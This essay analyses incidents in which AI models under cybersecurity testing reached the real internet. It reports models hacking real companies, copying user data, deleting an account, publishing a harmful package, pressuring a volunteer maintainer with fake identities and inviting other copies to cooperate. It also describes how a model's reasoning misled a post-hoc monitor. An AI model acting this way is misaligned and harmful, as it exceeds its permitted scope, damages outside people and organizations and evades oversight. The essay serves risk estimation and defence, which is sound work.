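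In these tests, a model tries to break into a made-up company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The results show how much the model could help a criminal. Testers switch off the safeguards that normally block such work, so safety depends heavily on keeping the test network cut off from the internet.

### Four intrusions and what ended them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its old tests in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, and its longer assessment that September added a fourth. In each case the instructions told the model it had no internet access, but a setup error had left a connection open. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several AI developers, had built all four tests.

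| Model | What it did | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's information | The run used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose name matched its fictional target, copied user data and deleted an account | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
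| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | The public repository removed the package within an hour, and the session later timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | The model recognized the company as real and stopped |

The people running the tests did not stop any of these intrusions, and learned of them only from the later search. Two ended by luck, because an allowance ran out or a system went down. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. The intrusions did some harm, but much less than they might have, so they can serve as precursors to a more damaging attack.

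Other companies' models also broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website after a similar setup error. Meta confirmed an intrusion in August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026), and a spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (Willison, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed break-ins at three companies in May (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

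These four disclosures are not independent evidence. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes them to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, whose fictional company shared its name with a real website. Anthropic's account differs in part, describing a separate scenario for each of its incidents, but all the incidents involved unintended internet access. Similarly, a single grid failure in the 2003 blackout produced eight reactor precursors.

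### How often did it happen?

In a separate case, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. In the worst of these, a model tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and shut the tests down within about an hour.

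The apparent rate depends enormously on which runs count as exposure:

| Exposure | Runs with unauthorized outside activity | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July search: cybersecurity tests that could have reached the internet | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's later search: records of almost every kind of testing and training | 7 of 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Irregular's advanced simulations | Not published | Below 1 in 10,000 |
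| AISI's test with deliberate access | 10 of 122 | 1 in 12 |

The two Anthropic rates differ by a factor of about 3,000, although they describe almost the same intrusions. The larger search is a poor denominator because it includes a lot of work in which nobody asked the model to attack anything, but it is useful for showing that similar incidents are probably not hidden elsewhere.

Even the 141,006 runs may be too broad a group. In five of the six runs from the July search, the model turned to outside systems after failing to reach its target or find the hidden information. If one run in 1,000 had got stuck this way, the rate among stuck runs would be 5 in 141, or 3.5%, which is much closer to AISI's figure. AISI also found that a setup error had made some of its tasks look impossible by permitted means. A useful measure of exposure would therefore be how often a model had both an open connection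 and a task it could not finish.

AISI's ten runs are not independent either. Nine came from the 43 runs of Mythos 5, a rate of 21%, and one came from the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some later runs found and used accounts that an earlier run had left behind, and OpenAI says its model reused a credential left by another company's model.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, found no evidence of such intrusions in an initial scan of its own tests. We cannot use this result to lower the estimated rate without knowing how many runs the scan covered.

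### The event tree

An event tree needs a definite end state, and "catastrophe" is too vague. The trial here uses a narrow one, in which a model in a cybersecurity test causes at least $10 million in damage to outside organizations. The initiating event is a test run with an internet connection that nobody intended. For that to end in serious damage, five things must happen:

1. The model breaks into an outside system.
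2. It keeps going despite signs that the system is real.
3. No monitor stops the run.
4. The defenses of the victim, or of services such as the software repository, fail to contain the attack.
5. The model reaches something valuable enough, and does enough to it, to cause $10 million in damage.

Anthropic has measured the first branch, and experiments can estimate the second and third. The last two are guesswork because they depend on which organization the model happens to find.

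AI developers have a major advantage over reactor analysts because they can restart a model from any point in a recorded run. Nobody could put the Browns Ferry crew back in the control room to see whether they would have opened the valve. Anthropic restarted the internal research model from where it had recognized a real company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the re-runs.

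Scoring the model's own restraint like a reactor barrier that happened to work gives it a 94.5% probability of failure over those ten actions, so the best conduct in the four incidents was mostly luck.

Anthropic notes that the chance of stopping eventually could be much higher. If each further stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance, 43% of runs would stop within 100 actions and 94% within 500. If the same runs failed to stop in every stretch, the figure would stay near 5.5% however long they lasted. Longer re-runs could help settle this, but another Claude model has to simulate the computers' responses, and the simulation may drift from how real systems behave.

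### Two answers, 4,300 times apart

The table gives two sets of assumed values for the branches after the break-in:

| What has to go wrong | Basis | Lower set | Higher set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model keeps going | Experiment | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| No monitor stops the run | Experiment | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Outside defenses fail to contain the attack | Guesswork | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Damage reaches $10 million | Guesswork | 0.001 | 0.05 |
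| **Probability of serious damage per break-in** | | **5 in a million** | **2.1 in 100** |

The lower value in the first row is roughly what would result if each of 120 actions gave an independent chance to stop. In the second row, the lower value applies if nearly all testers use effective monitors, and the higher value applies if half do not. For outside defenses, the lower set applies if most of them work as well as the software repository's, and the higher set applies if most victims notice as little as the two companies Anthropic contacted. The values for the damage are based only on judgment.

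Another 141,006 runs under the old conditions would bring about six break-ins. The expected number of seriously damaging attacks would then be

- lower set: 6 × 0.000005 = 0.00003, or a 1 in 33,000 chance of at least one
- higher set: 6 × 0.021 = 0.13, or about a 1 in 8 chance.

The answers differ by a factor of about 4,300, whereas the estimates from INPO and the first reactor analysts differed by a factor of about 30. Perfect experiments on the first two rows would shrink the gap by a factor of 19, but the two guesses would still leave the answers a factor of 225 apart. The record doesn't show which answer is right, because seven intrusions without serious damage rule out, at 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 35% per break-in.

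Studies of break-ins by human criminals might narrow the estimates in the last two rows, because a victim's losses depend partly on what an intruder can reach. But criminals choose their victims for money, whereas these models attacked whatever looked like a route to the hidden information.

### Monitors that the model's reasoning can persuade

The calculation also multiplies the branches as if they were independent. Anthropic replayed three of the incidents through safeguards that it had not used in the tests, and the results show why that is risky:

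| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for hacking requests, standard in released models | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Filter for dangerous actions by coding agents | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 7% | Denied 55% |
| Monitor that reads the records afterward | Would probably have missed it | Would have caught it | Would have caught it |

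The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the record, the share flagged rose to about 50%. The same reasoning therefore weakened two barriers, the model's own restraint and the monitor.

This is a common-cause failure, and it raises the estimate most when the barriers seem reliable. Suppose that in a fifth of the runs where a model keeps going, its reasoning also persuades the monitor. In the lower set, the monitor's failure probability rises from 0.05 to 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.24, and the estimate rises from 5 to 24 in a million. In the higher set, the estimate rises by only a fifth.

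Running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it would have covered all three incidents. Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve the problem. The monitor caught the internal research model only because the model had written down that it was causing harm, and a monitor that saw only actions would probably have missed that case.

Anthropic has since built monitors that block a run in progress, and found that they catch these incidents reliably. Known incidents are easier to catch than new ones, so a stronger test would stage new intrusions without warning the people responsible for the monitors. The monitors would have to catch all of about 60 staged intrusions to support the lower set's value of 0.05 by the 3/n rule. Reactor operators test their diesel generators for the same reason, so that they know how reliable the generators are before an emergency.

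### Counting rare behavior or extrapolating it

Analysts need another method to estimate the probability of behavior that has never appeared in a test. They could score every run by how far the model exceeded its permission, fit a curve to how quickly high scores become rare, and extend it to scores higher than any yet observed. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, supplies curves for this purpose.

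*Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods with simple counting, using mathematical analysis and artificial data rather than AI systems. Counting takes about 480/p samples to estimate a probability p to within 10% at 95% confidence, or 480 million samples for an event with a 1 in a million chance. Anthropic searched about that many records, but the records cover many different tasks, so they are not 480 million trials of the same situation.

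An analyst who knows the family of curve that the data follow, such as a bell curve, needs far fewer samples. But the extreme-value method needed more samples than counting for probabilities of about 1 in a million or higher, even when its assumptions held exactly. In another experiment, where the curve was only approximately right, more than a billion samples did not bring the estimate within 10% of the true value.

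An estimate of a rare event's probability can depend more on the curve fitted to the data than on the amount of data. For one data set with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, a bell curve gave a 4 in a million chance of exceeding 16.3, while an extreme-value curve gave a chance about 1,000 times higher. Estimates of how often aircraft over the Atlantic make large height errors also depend on the choice of curve.

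These results favor counting over extrapolation for estimating the break-in rate. If the six runs in 141,006 are independent, they give a 95% range of 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000. That range is wide, but it adds little to the uncertainty of the final estimate, which already spans a factor of thousands. Any evidence about how often break-ins cause serious damage would be much more useful than more data on how often they occur. Extrapolation could need fewer samples than counting for much rarer behavior, but there would be no practical way to check the curve.

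### Models replaced within months

A failure rate for one model may not apply to the next. Anthropic built a simulated version of the tests in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area, and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting harmful code or breaking into an outside system, in 82% of runs. The older Opus 4.7 did so in 22% of runs, the newer Opus 5 in 31%, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

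An analyst who used Opus 4.7's rate to predict Mythos 5's would have underestimated it by a factor of almost four, and using Mythos 5's rate would have led to overestimates for its successors. The rates do not follow a steady trend that would allow a correction. Anthropic thinks that leaving some exercises about respecting limits out of Mythos 5's training probably contributed to its higher rate.

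Test setups also change, just as nuclear plants did after each event. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced changes including tighter monitoring and new requirements for outside testers. If testers follow the new rules, the old break-in rate should be too high for future tests of the same kind.

Developers can repeat the experiments on each new model before its release, whereas reactor analysts had to wait years for new operating experience. This works well for barriers that depend on the model's behavior, but it does not help with routes to an accident that only a more capable model could find, because the old experiments would not include those routes.

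### Models that take the world for a test

The 82% may be too high for a real setting. In every simulated run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it described in its reasoning the computers, or the people and bots it met, as fake, which in the simulation was correct. The simulation also used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behavior. A common objection to testing AI concerns the opposite error, that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test, which would make measured failure rates too low.

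But Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation. Anthropic re-ran the incident from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added evidence that the environment was real. The share of re-runs in which the model's reasoning acknowledged this rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share with out-of-bounds actions stayed near 45%. An explicit statement that the site was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every re-run, although in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

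The internal research model was even more sensitive to wording. It stopped in every re-run when researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the situation was real, and in none when the sentence said that the internet was simulated. The probability at the second branch of the tree can therefore take almost any value, depending on the text in the model's context. The estimate should give the range across plausible situations instead of one average.

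Such experiments can improve safety even when they don't produce a probability. A reminder of which systems were in bounds stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs when it came just before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Testers could therefore repeat the limits throughout a run, with very little effort.

### Many copies with the same flaw

Reactors of the same design share some faults, but copies of an AI model share nearly all of theirs. Suppose that 1,000 copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule on a given day. If the copies are independent, on average one breaks a rule each day, and there is almost no chance that a hundred will do so on the same day. If the cause is a shared trigger that appears on one day in 1,000, the long-run average is still one per day, but all 1,000 copies break the rule on the day the trigger appears.

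A count of minor incidents could give the same average rate in both cases even though the danger differed. It might also show no sign of the flaw for years if the trigger had not yet appeared. Testing several copies under the same unusual conditions would reveal the flaw, but only if someone thought of the right conditions.

Each of Anthropic's four incidents involved one copy of a model working alone, so the event tree has no branch for coordinated action. In AISI's test, however, a model left public messages inviting other copies to cooperate, which suggests that the tree may need such a branch.

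### Routes outside the tree

The narrow end state makes the calculation possible, but the tree is still incomplete. It starts from an accidental internet connection, whereas AISI's connection was deliberate and OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face after exploiting a previously unknown flaw to get online. Each of these cases needs its own initiating event and frequency. There is also no agreed list of the routes by which AI might cause a much larger disaster, and a low estimate for accidents during tests would not show that those routes are safe.

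Ranking the incidents is easier than estimating a probability, but the order depends on whether they are ranked by the harm done or by the protection that remained. In July, Anthropic described the Opus 4.7 intrusions as having the most serious impact because they reached a company's production data. By September it was most concerned about Mythos 5.

A precursor ranking would probably also put Mythos 5 first. Its package was available to anyone for most of an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security companies checking new software. If ordinary developers had installed it first, the damage could have spread to many organizations.

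The internal research model belongs higher than a ranking by outcome would put it. Such a ranking would place it near the bottom because it stopped by itself, but in about 19 of every 20 re-runs the same model was still going ten actions later.
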